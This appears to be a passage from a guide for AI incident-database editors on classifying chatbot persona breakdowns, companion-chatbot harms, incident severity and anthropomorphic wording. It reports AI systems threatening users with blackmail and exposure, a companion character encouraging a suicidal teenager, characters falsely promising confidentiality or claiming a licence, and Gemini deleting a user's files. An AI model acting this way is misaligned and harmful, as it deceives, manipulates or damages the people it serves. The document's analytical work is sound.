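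The verdict and the origin both remain "undetermined" until somebody publishes dated versions of SOUL.md. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so the editor would need the operator's logs to learn which model wrote the post. The AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page lists the file as an implicated system, so researchers can find the case through its persona instructions.

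### The verdicts compared

Bold type marks the criterion that mattered most to each verdict. The row for Tay excludes tweets it copied on request.

| Case | Departure | Persistence | No request | Different self | Spread | Persona breakdown? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Known | Potential | **Potential** | No | Potential | Yes (potential) | User-elicited (potential) |
| ChatGPT gibberish, 2024 | **No** | Known | Known | No | Known | No (known) | Operator-induced (known) |
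| Gemini "Please die", 2024 | Known | **No** | Potential | No | No | No (potential) | Unknown |
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | **Potential** | Known | Known | No | Known | Yes (potential) | Operator-induced (known) |
| Gemini loops, 2025 | Known | Known | Potential | **Known** | Unknown | Yes (potential) | Unknown |
| ChatGPT goblins, 2025–26 | **No** | Known | Known | No | Known | No (known) | Operator-induced (known) |
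| Yuanbao replies, January 2026 | Known | **Potential** | Known | Potential | No | Yes (potential) | Emergent (potential) |
| Yuanbao image, February 2026 | Known | **No** | Potential | No | No | No (potential) | Unknown |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | **Unknown** | Potential | Potential | Unknown | Unknown | Undetermined | Unknown |

Departure decided the most cases, four of the nine, and persistence decided three. In the four departure cases, the deciding facts were what the operator had intended and how the system normally behaved, not how offensive the output was. An editor with time for only one more enquiry should therefore usually look for a dated behaviour document, prompt or persona file.

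## Companion chatbots whose character is the product

Bing's declaration of love counts as evidence of a persona breakdown because Microsoft had built a search assistant. A companion chatbot such as Replika may say the same words because its company intended it to. Companions normally have a name, a history and professed feelings, so an editor who treats these as signs of a different self will flag ordinary behaviour. The right baseline for a companion is the particular character it was designed to play. A companion can stay fully in character and still do harm, through its design or the way somebody uses it.

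### Character.AI: a character that stayed in role

Character.AI's app lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and other characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

Several of the conversations appear in *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway's ruling on which of Garcia's claims could go ahead in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. A judge has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true at that stage, so the order's account is not a finding of fact. It also contains at least one error, dating Setzer's last messages to February 2025, four months after the lawsuit began.

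Setzer talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. He told one of them, Daenerys Targaryen, that he would keep living and try to get back to her. The character returned his affection and asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's interest. In their last exchange, he asked what it would say if he came home right then, and it urged him to. These replies were in character, since a fictional queen in love might well demand loyalty and welcome someone home. The alleged failure is that the chatbot kept playing the part when the boy talking to it was in danger.

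Garcia (2025) made the same point to the US Senate, testifying that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a person. She also described his companion as posing as both a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist, but in the court's account the therapist was a separate character. The distinction matters because claiming to hold a therapist's licence would be out of character for Daenerys but not for a character written as a therapist.

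It can be unclear who wrote a character's specification. A user creates a custom character by entering a name, a description and a definition, but Garcia alleges that the result depends mainly on the company's programming and training data. Users can also write personas for themselves, and Setzer had at least two. An editor should therefore look for the company's own rules and the user's persona, as well as the character's description, before setting a baseline.

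The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company's position was that the suit targeted "expressive content". Conway let several claims proceed, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

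Editors can similarly distinguish a chatbot's outputs, such as what Daenerys wrote, from its design, such as the lack of any response to a child's suicidal messages. But Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove a defect, and no trial followed. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the defendants also settled four other cases and that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

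Nine months later, CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* still described the settlements with the five families as "preliminary". An entry should give the status as "dismissed after an agreement to settle, allegations untested at trial".

Character Technologies has since filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). On 2 December it announced that it would sell the app to a new company, Smirks and Pangs, for $24.7 million in cash and license its technology to Disney for $20 million. Both deals need a judge's approval. *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked on 3 December for the hearing to be postponed by a week.

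According to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, the buyer will not acquire the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, but editors may have nobody to ask for the original conversations, so court filings that quote them are worth saving now.

### Replika: a character the company changed

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Replika's parent company, Luka, strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". On 24 March Luka let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

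In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the reaction in 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote on Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They used software to classify each post's tone and emotion, and a list of phrases such as "I feel alone" to find posts that mentioned mental health.

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
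|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same way in early 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the February change probably contributed to the rise. Two of the researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad. Of these, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing it altogether.

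The mental health figures are weaker. The "before" figure is based on four posts, and upset users had more reason to post, so a fivefold rise in the share of posts does not mean five times as many users were unwell. De Freitas and his colleagues acknowledge that this part of their research is correlational. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) nevertheless presents the Reddit figures as causal evidence.

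The causal evidence comes from a separate experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Participants imagined an update that either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and uninterested in them. Average mourning scores were 8.5 for the unchanged companion and 50.6 for the cold one. When participants could also restore the original, the score for the cold companion fell to 39.0. The experiment shows that imagining a change of character makes people expect to grieve, but it did not measure anyone's health after a real change.

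Under the decision rule, a Replika companion that refused erotic roleplay after the update did not have a persona breakdown, because Luka had changed the specification and the companion followed it. Users reasonably compared it with the companion they had known in January, but the rule's baseline is the current specification.

The update may have done more than make companions refuse erotic roleplay. Only subscribers had access to that feature, but users without a subscription also reported that their companions' personalities had changed. If Luka meant to remove one feature and the companions became colder in general, the coldness would be an unintended departure. An editor would need conversations from before and after the update to tell whether this happened, so the verdict on the wider change is "undetermined".

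Users' sense that a companion has become someone else cannot settle this question, because even an imagined improvement can produce it. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people imagined that their companion had become better at understanding language and staying on topic. Their average score for identity discontinuity, the feeling that it was no longer the same companion, was 45.7, compared with 18.4 when nothing had changed.

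### xAI's companions: provocation in the specification

xAI added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025, within a week of the MechaHitler posts. One of them, Ani, was an anime-style girlfriend, and a copy of her prompt that circulated online called for jealousy and codependence. Another, a red panda called Rudi, had a "Bad Rudi" mode that insulted users.

Bad Rudi was in character when it swore at a user, though someone who saw only a screenshot could easily mistake the insults for another Grok breakdown. It would depart from its specification if it turned gentle. Ani's jealousy was also in character if the circulated prompt was genuine. An editor relying on that prompt should grade the verdict on Ani "potential".

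Ani also shows why an enquiry needs to check for harm even when a chatbot matches its specification. Ani's jealous-girlfriend persona may amuse one adult but encourage another to drop their friends. xAI's instructions would have made that harm more likely, even though nothing malfunctioned.

### A test with two questions

An editor can code these cases by asking two questions and recording the answers separately.

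1. **Did the behaviour match the character's specification?** Include any rules about when the character should stop.
2. **Was the specification itself unsafe?** Ask what would happen if the chatbot followed it perfectly with the people likely to use it.

During testing by two consumer groups, a therapist character on Character.AI promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The promise was in character, since a therapist would say much the same, but it was untrue. The company held the conversations and later offered users' private chats for sale in its bankruptcy. The design was unsafe because it let the character promise confidentiality that only the company could provide.

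Pennsylvania's lawsuit against Character.AI alleges that a character claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. A made-up licence number would be harmless in a novel, but a user looking for treatment might rely on it.

The second question also covers what a specification leaves out. A romantic character's description may contain nothing objectionable and still lack any instruction to drop the role when a user mentions suicide. The likely audience matters too. Garcia alleges that Character.AI's app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. If so, its designers had to expect children to use it.

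A company's later restrictions are only modest evidence that the earlier design was unsafe. In autumn 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end back-and-forth chats for users under 18, citing questions about how teenagers should use the technology. The announcement suggests the company saw a risk but does not show that the earlier design caused any particular injury.

Sometimes the character specification is reasonable and the harm comes from how a person uses the chatbot. An adult might lose sleep and work by spending too much time with a companion that is kind, honest about being software and quick to suggest a break. Code 5.1 in the MIT scheme, overreliance and unsafe use, fits that case without implying that the character was badly written.

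Comparing the first answer with whether anyone suffered harm gives four combinations.

| Character and outcome | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| In character, harmful | Daenerys goes on playing a lover to a suicidal 14-year-old (alleged) | Harm label and a note on the design |
| In character, harmless | An interviewer character puts practice questions to a jobseeker | Nothing |
| Out of character, harmful | Bing threatens von Hagen | Harm label and persona breakdown, if the episode meets the rule |
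| Out of character, harmless | A Character.AI chatbot jumps to an unrelated part of a role-play | At most an issue or a variant |

The last example comes from a user's complaint quoted in *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about romance with chatbots. The user wrote that the chatbot "just switches up" to a different part of the story. The chatbot may have lost track of the scene while staying in character, so even the departure from character is only "potential". The study groups complaints like this under technical issues, which seems right unless the chatbot's personality changes too.

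### When a companion leaves its role to threaten or manipulate

Suppose a company specifies that its companion chatbot should be a cheerful, supportive friend. When a user mentions cancelling his subscription, the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without him. It then threatens to send his private messages to his employer.

The plea in the first reply may be manipulative, but it could be in character, particularly if the company told the companion to discourage people from leaving. The threat does not fit a supportive friend under any reading. An editor should code the two replies separately, recording the plea in a design note and the threat as a departure. If the companion makes no further threats, the episode fails the persistence criterion and the threat is a single harmful output. If it keeps threatening the user and the other criteria hold, the episode is a persona breakdown, and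 the entry should still mention the plea. The company's design may have led the user to confide the secrets that the threat relied on.

Such threats are harder to recognise during role-play. One useful sign is a reference to something outside the story, such as the user's real employer, account or family. The absence of such a reference does not show that a message is harmless. "Come home" was part of the story that Setzer and the Daenerys character were telling, but the alleged harm happened outside it.

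A companion chatbot can also leave its role for a good reason. If the Daenerys chatbot had stopped speaking as a queen and given Setzer a crisis line number, the change of voice would have been abrupt. But where the company's rules call for such a change, an editor should not count it as a departure from the intended persona, because that persona includes when the chatbot should drop the role.

### Filing all companion harms as breakdowns, or none

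Filing every companion harm as a persona breakdown would point readers to the wrong remedy. The usual fix for a breakdown is to restore the intended character, which would have changed nothing for Setzer because the Daenerys chatbot had stayed in character. The label would also make a company's design decision look like a malfunction. In Replika's case, it would hide that Luka chose to change its companions after a regulator's order. Breakdown counts would then combine several different problems, and might rise simply because more people had started using companions.

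Excluding all companion chatbots from the persona breakdown category would leave out the cases in which a character did turn on its user. An editor might dismiss those cases as role-play, and a researcher looking for precedents to Sydney would not find them. The exclusion would also remove any reason to ask whether Replika's companions changed more than Luka intended.

Existing records do not always contain enough information to distinguish design harm from breakdown. The MIT AI Risk Repository's description of one Character.AI incident, as quoted by Jones, refers to "grooming, sexualized roleplay, and predatory behavior toward users posing as minors". This describes the conduct clearly but does not establish whether somebody had written the characters to behave that way. Adding a sentence on how the characters were specified, or stating that this is unknown, would help a later reader make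 the distinction.

New reporting duties will fill only part of this gap. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbot operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts may help show how many users were at risk, but an editor will still need the conversation and the character's description to classify a particular case.

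## Incident or hazard, and how severe

A companion chatbot can do serious harm while staying in character. Because a persona breakdown may also hurt no one, an entry needs a separate judgement of whether harm occurred and, if so, how serious it was. That judgement depends partly on whose definitions the editor uses, because the same event can count as an incident in one database and a hazard in another.

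### How the definitions differ

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, give the OECD's version. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) harm to people's health;
- (b) disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
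- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A serious incident involves a death or a serious form of the harms that define an incident. The highest category, a disaster, is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its ability to cope.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines incidents more broadly, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment (quoted in Paeth and colleagues). An allegation is enough, and so is a near miss, which the OECD would call a hazard. AIID also has a category of "issues" for harm that has yet to occur or be detected, which its editors plan to align with the OECD's hazards. Near misses would still be incidents for AIID and hazards for the OECD. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and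 Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents, which it defines as events that did or could have caused harm.

CSET, the Georgetown centre behind one of AIID's coding schemes, sorts events into three levels, which Hoffmann and Frase explain with a self-driving car that runs a red light. It is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and an issue if the junction is empty. AIID would count the first two as incidents, but the OECD would count only the first.

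In the version for AIID, these levels apply only to tangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase decided not to separate actual from potential intangible harm, because the distinction was unclear and news reports often lacked the detail needed to make it. An editor therefore cannot tell from CSET's codes whether a hateful post actually harmed anyone.

The European Union's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which excludes near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

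The EU wording is close to the OECD's definition of a serious incident, but two differences matter for chatbots. The EU's rights clause does not require the infringement to be serious, and its last clause leaves out communities. A serious incident under the EU definition must also be reported to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. An editor who writes "serious incident" should therefore state which definition applies.

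### Offence, fear and damaged reputations

| Effect | OECD incident | AIID incident | CSET codes for AIID | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence alone | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Fear or distress | Yes, as harm to health | Yes, if someone alleges harm | No category | Only if the harm to health is serious |
| Hate speech | Yes, as a rights violation | Yes | Yes, as detrimental content | Only if it infringes the relevant EU law |
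| Operator's reputation | Yes, as harm to property | Unclear | No category | Unclear, and only if serious |

CSET's scheme can still capture some consequences of fear. Hoffmann and Frase point out that intangible harm can lead to tangible harm, as when psychological harm requires treatment that costs money. If a user pays for therapy because a chatbot's threat frightened them, the bill counts as financial loss even though the fear itself isn't recorded. An editor using CSET's codes should look for such consequences before entering "no tangible harm".

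The OECD's definition includes distress but does not specify how much is enough. Its monitor, AIM, has applied a very low threshold. In the OECD's record of Copilot's "godlike" persona, the software-generated explanation for classifying the event as harmful is that users had received threatening messages. But some of them had pasted in a prompt to produce the threats and may have found them funny.

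A statement from the person concerned is better evidence. Vidhay Reddy said Gemini's "Please die" message scared him for more than a day, which is enough to record distress, though not a medical injury. If nobody has described their reaction, "psychological harm possible" is more accurate than "psychological harm".

AIM has applied the category of harm to communities just as loosely. The OECD's record of Grok in July 2025 includes an article about the chatbot attributing a clip from a *Hunger Games* film to another film. The software classed this as an incident because the mistake spread false information. By that standard, almost any public error by a chatbot would count as an incident.

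If embarrassment to the operator counts as harm to property, a strange conversation can become an incident merely because newspapers write about it. AIM's record of Bing comes close to this, since the only harm type it lists is reputational. An editor can record damage to the operator's reputation as a harm type but should look for harm to someone else before calling the event an incident.

### Sydney, Grok and Gemini under each definition

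| Episode | OECD | AIID | CSET codes for AIID | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Incident if users' distress counts, otherwise hazard | Incident | Threats may be detrimental content | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | Incident | Incident | Detrimental content | Possible, but needs a legal finding |
| Gemini's loops | Hazard, or incident if the lost work had value | Incident | Financial loss, if anyone shows it | No |

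**Sydney** is the hardest of the three to classify. The new Bing was available only to a limited group of testers, and the best evidence of harm is Roose's statement that the conversation left him deeply unsettled. That is real distress, but he reported no illness or lasting effect. Under the OECD's definition, it is reasonable to call this an "incident" at the "potential" level.

Bing's threat to blackmail and hack Seth Lazar was not a near miss for blackmail under CSET's scheme, which defines a near miss as a case where only chance or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. Bing could search the web and write replies, but nobody has shown that it could break into an account or publish a secret. The threat could still have frightened Lazar, even if Bing could not carry it out. The entry should therefore record any fear he reported, but not list blackmail as a harm that nearly happened.

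Grok's posts are the clearest incident, because they were public and attacked an identifiable group. Under CSET's scheme, intangible harm does not need a named victim if the affected people share a characteristic, such as religion. AIM's explanation mentions hate speech and incitement to violence, which supports its human-rights code. AIM also lists psychological harm, but its explanation does not identify anyone who suffered it.

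It is less certain whether Grok's posts meet the EU definition of a "serious incident". They could if they infringed the relevant obligations under EU law, even if nobody's health suffered. Angry statements from governments do not establish an infringement, so the entry should read "not established" until a court or regulator rules.

The worst harm from **Gemini's loops** was lost work. Duncan Haldane's conversation ended with Gemini deleting the code files it had created. If those files were worth something to him, the deletion counts as an incident under the OECD's property clause. If not, it is still a plausible hazard, because another user might lose something valuable.

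Hoffmann and Frase allow organisations to add lost time as a tangible harm, and give the example of a vehicle repair depot. The codes for AIID do not include lost time, so an hour spent rewriting the files would count only if it cost money. Users who only watched Gemini insult itself were not clearly harmed under any of the definitions.

### The severity scales in use

Once the status is settled, the editor has to decide how serious the event was. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the OECD's proposed severity options as hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. These options combine whether harm occurred and how serious it was or could have been in one field. Their order can mislead, because a serious hazard, which could have killed somebody, comes before an ordinary incident, which might have briefly upset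 one person.

AIM has its own severity field, which Perset and colleagues describe as mostly about physical harm, with values that include hazard, injury and death. Psychological harm fits none of these well. For Grok's posts, the field contains only "AI incident", which repeats the status and does not indicate how severe the posts were.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". An earlier version had ten categories. MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The psychological category is an improvement for persona incidents, because distress no longer has to be recorded under another heading or left out.

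The new category's lowest rating, "negligible", is hard to interpret, however, because MIT also uses it when the reports mention no harm of that type. For Sydney, it could mean that users were barely affected or that journalists never asked them. The language model that assigns the ratings cannot recover information the journalists left out. Mylius presented the original tool as a proof of concept.

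The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, and MIT warns that it misses harm that builds up across many events. Perset and Aranda's OECD definition of a serious incident allows for this accumulation. If a chatbot mildly upset 10,000 people, an editor could argue under that definition that the series was serious, even if each incident rated "negligible" on MIT's scale.

A severity scale that includes extreme disasters can also be less useful for comparing milder incidents. In an expert survey by the research group MIT FutureTech, "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in economic damage. The survey's scale is related to the tracker's but not identical. Any five-level scale that leaves room for events of that size will put Sydney, Grok and Gemini close together at the bottom.

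### Five entries instead of one score

These episodes would be easier to distinguish if five facts were recorded separately: the harm, the number of people affected, the groups they belong to (including children), the system's autonomy and how long the episode lasted. The OECD's reporting framework already has fields for the first four. It also has a field for when an event first occurred, but none for how long it lasted.

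| Entry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | None reported | Brief distress or a few hours' lost work | Lasting distress, hate speech against a group, or a large loss | Death or serious injury |
| People exposed | None outside testing | Up to 100 | 101 to 10,000 | More than 10,000 |
| Duration | One output | Less than a day | One day to a month | More than a month |
| Vulnerability | No sign | Possible | Known for some of those exposed | Known for most of those exposed |
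| Power to act | Replies only to the user | Publishes to other people | Changes the user's files or accounts | Acts on other people's systems or on physical equipment |

People count as exposed if they received the output or saw it where the chatbot posted it, but not if they only came across it in a newspaper. Sources of vulnerability include age, poor mental health and membership of a group that the output attacks.

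The scores below are illustrative. The levels are a suggestion, and nobody has tested whether editors would apply them consistently. Another editor could reasonably raise or lower several scores by one.

| Entry | Sydney | Grok, July 2025 | Gemini's loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm | 1 (Roose's distress) | 2 (hate speech) | 1 (deleted code) |
| People exposed | 1 (few documented users) | 3 (public posts, audience estimated) | 1 (three documented users) |
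| Duration | 2 (7 to 17 February) | 1 (about 16 hours) | 3 (June to August) |
| Vulnerability | 0 (no sign) | 2 (Jewish users of X) | 0 (no sign) |
| Power to act | 0 (replied to the user) | 1 (posted publicly) | 2 (deleted files) |

Adding up each column gives a poor measure of severity. The totals are 4 for Sydney, 9 for Grok and 7 for Gemini, and Gemini's is far too high for an episode in which the worst known result was some lost code. It comes mainly from how long the loops lasted and Gemini's ability to delete files.

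Gemini's total also depends on how many people the loops reached, which is poorly known. If they reached more than 10,000, which the reported figure of less than 1 percent of Gemini's traffic does not rule out, the exposure score would rise to 3 and the total to 9, the same as Grok's.

The five scores should therefore stay separate. Realised harm measures how bad the episode was, while the other four help a reader judge how bad a similar one could be. If Bing had declared its love in the same words to a lonely 14-year-old instead of a technology columnist, the vulnerability score would have been higher. Gemini's score of 2 for power to act is a good reason to take the loops seriously as a hazard, even though a chatbot calling itself a disgrace to the universe is mostly funny.

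Each score also needs a confidence level and a source. When nobody has looked, "unknown" is better than 0, which would repeat the fault in MIT's "negligible".

### Whether a harmless episode deserves a record

Some bizarre episodes score 0 for realised harm, and a strict editor would leave them out. The argument for including them is that they can help people anticipate something worse. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields routinely collect near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Hoffmann (2025) similarly argues in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that comprehensive incident reporting helps people identify emerging risks.

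Deepa Gupta's early complaint about Sydney is a good example. Gupta reported no injury, but a public database entry might have led a journalist or safety researcher to ask about the chatbot before the new Bing launched. However, the complaint was already on Microsoft's support forum, so a database entry might have had no more effect than the post did.

A broader approach would record any event that made the public uneasy. Paeth and colleagues mention a proposal to collect "algorithmic troubles", events that make people anxious about how a system works. Sydney would qualify, but so would many harmless screenshots, and the choice among them would depend largely on who complained the loudest.

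The main objection to recording such episodes is that it would add to AIID's existing bias towards newsworthy incidents, which comes from its reliance on the press. Suppose a famous chatbot and an obscure one each produce 1,000 bizarre but harmless conversations in a year. If the press covers 5 percent of the famous chatbot's conversations and 0.5 percent of the obscure one's, the database will contain 50 records for the first and five for the second, so the famous chatbot will look ten times worse even though both behaved equally badly.

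The same bias can distort trends in severity. An earlier page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that, over seven years, the toxic and malicious content category received fewer "negligible" ratings each year. The ratings alone cannot show whether this happened because chatbots and image generators produced worse content or because journalists became better at finding the worst examples.

Press bias is a poor reason to discard the records, though, because one well-documented case can reveal a fault even if it is atypical. A reasonable compromise is to record a harmless episode as a hazard only if the editor can describe a sequence of events that could lead to harm and at least one of those events happened.

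Gemini's loops pass this test because the chatbot deleted files. Gupta's complaint passes if the replies were authentic, since a more trusting or vulnerable user might have believed the threats. ChatGPT's frequent references to goblins fail because nobody has described how they would hurt anyone.

An incident database can file repeats of a known hazard as variants under the first record, so that a week of viral screenshots does not become 50 entries. Published totals should separate hazards from incidents that caused harm. Comparing how often two chatbots go wrong would require the number of conversations each one had and a consistent way of sampling them, and usually only the operators can supply either.

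## Describing the behaviour without claiming feelings

Many readers will see only an entry's title and description. Both are hard to write for a persona breakdown, because the plainest words for what the chatbot did ("it lost its temper", "it fell in love") also imply that it has feelings. Companies' own terms, such as "looping bug", avoid this but usually imply a cause.

### The words in existing entries

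The AI Incident Database's *Bing Chat Tentatively Hallucinated in Extended Conversations with Users* takes its main verb from human perception. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), argue that words like "hallucination" combine a narrow technical meaning with a human one. "Tentatively" probably expresses the editor's caution about the label, but it modifies the verb, so the title reads as if Bing hallucinated hesitantly. The entry's description is more careful. It attributes the account to early testers and mentions a tendency to "emulate emotions through an unintended persona", which presents the emotion as imitation and the character as a mistake.

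The AI Incident Database's Japanese page on Bing's threats, *BingのAI検索ツールがユーザーへの脅迫を宣言したと報道*, has a machine-translated title that means roughly "Bing's AI search tool reportedly declared threats against users". The title is ambiguous because declaring a threat can mean making one or identifying one. Bing did both, threatening von Hagen and calling him a "potential threat".

The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini Reportedly Exhibits Repetitive Self-Deprecating Responses Attributed to Bug* uses "self-deprecating" in its title and "self-loathing" in its description. "Self-deprecating" can describe a sentence, but "self-loathing" is a feeling.

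| Wording | Used by | Implied mind or intent | Implied blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tentatively hallucinated" | AIID | Faulty perception | The chatbot |
| "Emulate emotions through an unintended persona" | AIID | Imitated feeling | The chatbot, perhaps its makers |
| "Declared threats" | AIID | A deliberate act | The chatbot |
| "Self-loathing statements" | AIID | A feeling about itself | The chatbot |
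| "Unhinged", "moody and combative" | Press | An unstable temperament | The chatbot |
| "Annoying infinite looping bug" | Google | None | A software fault |
| "Confuse the underlying chat model" | Microsoft | Something capable of confusion | Long sessions, and so partly the users |

As the last row shows, companies do not always use mechanical terms. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said of Roose's conversation that the more you "tease" the model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. The remark, quoted in Vice's *Bing Is Not Sentient, Does Not Have Feelings, Is Not Alive* (2023), attributes a human disorder to the model and partly blames the user.

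Incident descriptions generated by software can also attribute a motive to users. The explanation in the OECD record of Copilot's "godlike" persona describes the chatbot as "maliciously manipulated", but pasting in a prompt is not evidence of malice.

### What experiments have found about readers

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that human-like wording shifts apparent agency away from the companies that build and deploy a system. Experimental support for this claim is mixed.

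*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 815 people in the United States before and after a reading task. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plain language. The human-like text on language models used the phrase "how they think" where the plain text used "the mechanisms behind them". Participants also ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for various harms.

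The researchers compared two hypotheses with a Bayes factor:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) ÷ P(data | effect).

A value of 3 means that the data are three times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it did. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. For language models alone, they favoured no effect on seven, including the developer's responsibility. The result for the AI's own responsibility was inconclusive.

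The other 97 participants read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI and afterwards had a clearly more negative view of its effect on society, so reading could change opinions within one session. But the warnings did not noticeably change how people ranked users' or developers' responsibility either (BF₀₁ of 4.83 and 3.27), so the study did not show that its responsibility questions could detect a change. Participants also read general articles and then judged unrelated scenarios, whereas readers of an incident record assign blame for the event it describes.

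Petersen and Almor (2025) tested something closer to that situation in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the advice "was generated by Dr A.I." Participants then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

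Petersen and Almor conclude that describing the AI as the agent led participants to hold the company less responsible. Their statistical model supports this (p = 0.036), but the company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agent version (72.1 compared with 69.3). They rightly point out that averages describe such unevenly distributed ratings poorly, but an effect that appears in the model and not in the averages needs replication. The agent wording raised ratings of the AI's own responsibility only among participants with little experience of AI.

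Other studies have found that describing AI in human-like terms has little overall effect on trust or blame. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), by Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two colleagues, surveyed 954 people and found that they were no more likely to trust a product when its description was human-like. The kind of product and the type of human-like wording seemed to matter more. In a Vanderbilt thesis, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, participants read about bad medical advice from a human or from an AI described in human or mechanical terms. The style of description alone had no significant effect on how they attributed responsibility, but whether the adviser was human did.

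Blame can also depend on which parties a reader is allowed to choose. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had mock jurors divide fault between victim, deployer, user and AI system, then divide it again without the AI. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants initially gave these parties 10, 40, 35 and 15 percent. If the deployer is fully answerable for its system, its share should rise to 55 percent once the AI is removed. The study calls departures from that result "blame leakage", for example when some of the AI's 15 percent goes to the victim. An incident entry that makes the chatbot the subject of every sentence may create a similar problem, because it presents the chatbot, which cannot pay, as the culprit and leaves the company's share unclear.

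### Feeling words and mechanical words

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) would remove not only words for emotions but also statements that a chatbot makes mistakes or that someone "asked" it something, because such verbs imply that it can communicate and intends to. They also object to making the system the agent in a sentence, because this hides the people who built and used it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that current legal frameworks hold people and organisations, not tools, responsible.

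This is a strong argument for naming the company wherever the company acted. "xAI released an update" is clearer and easier to check than "Grok went rogue". But Bender and Inie's main alternative, describing what people use a system to do, works poorly when the system did something nobody wanted, such as when Bing produced a declaration of love that Roose had not sought.

Purely mechanical wording can also make episodes harder to compare. An editor could accurately describe both Bing's threats and ChatGPT's gibberish as "anomalous text generation", but only the threats were hostile and addressed to somebody. A researcher searching for threats would miss the Bing record, and a search for anomalies would return every sort of fault. Calling an episode a "bug" also suggests, before anyone has established the cause, that it was an accident a patch will fix.

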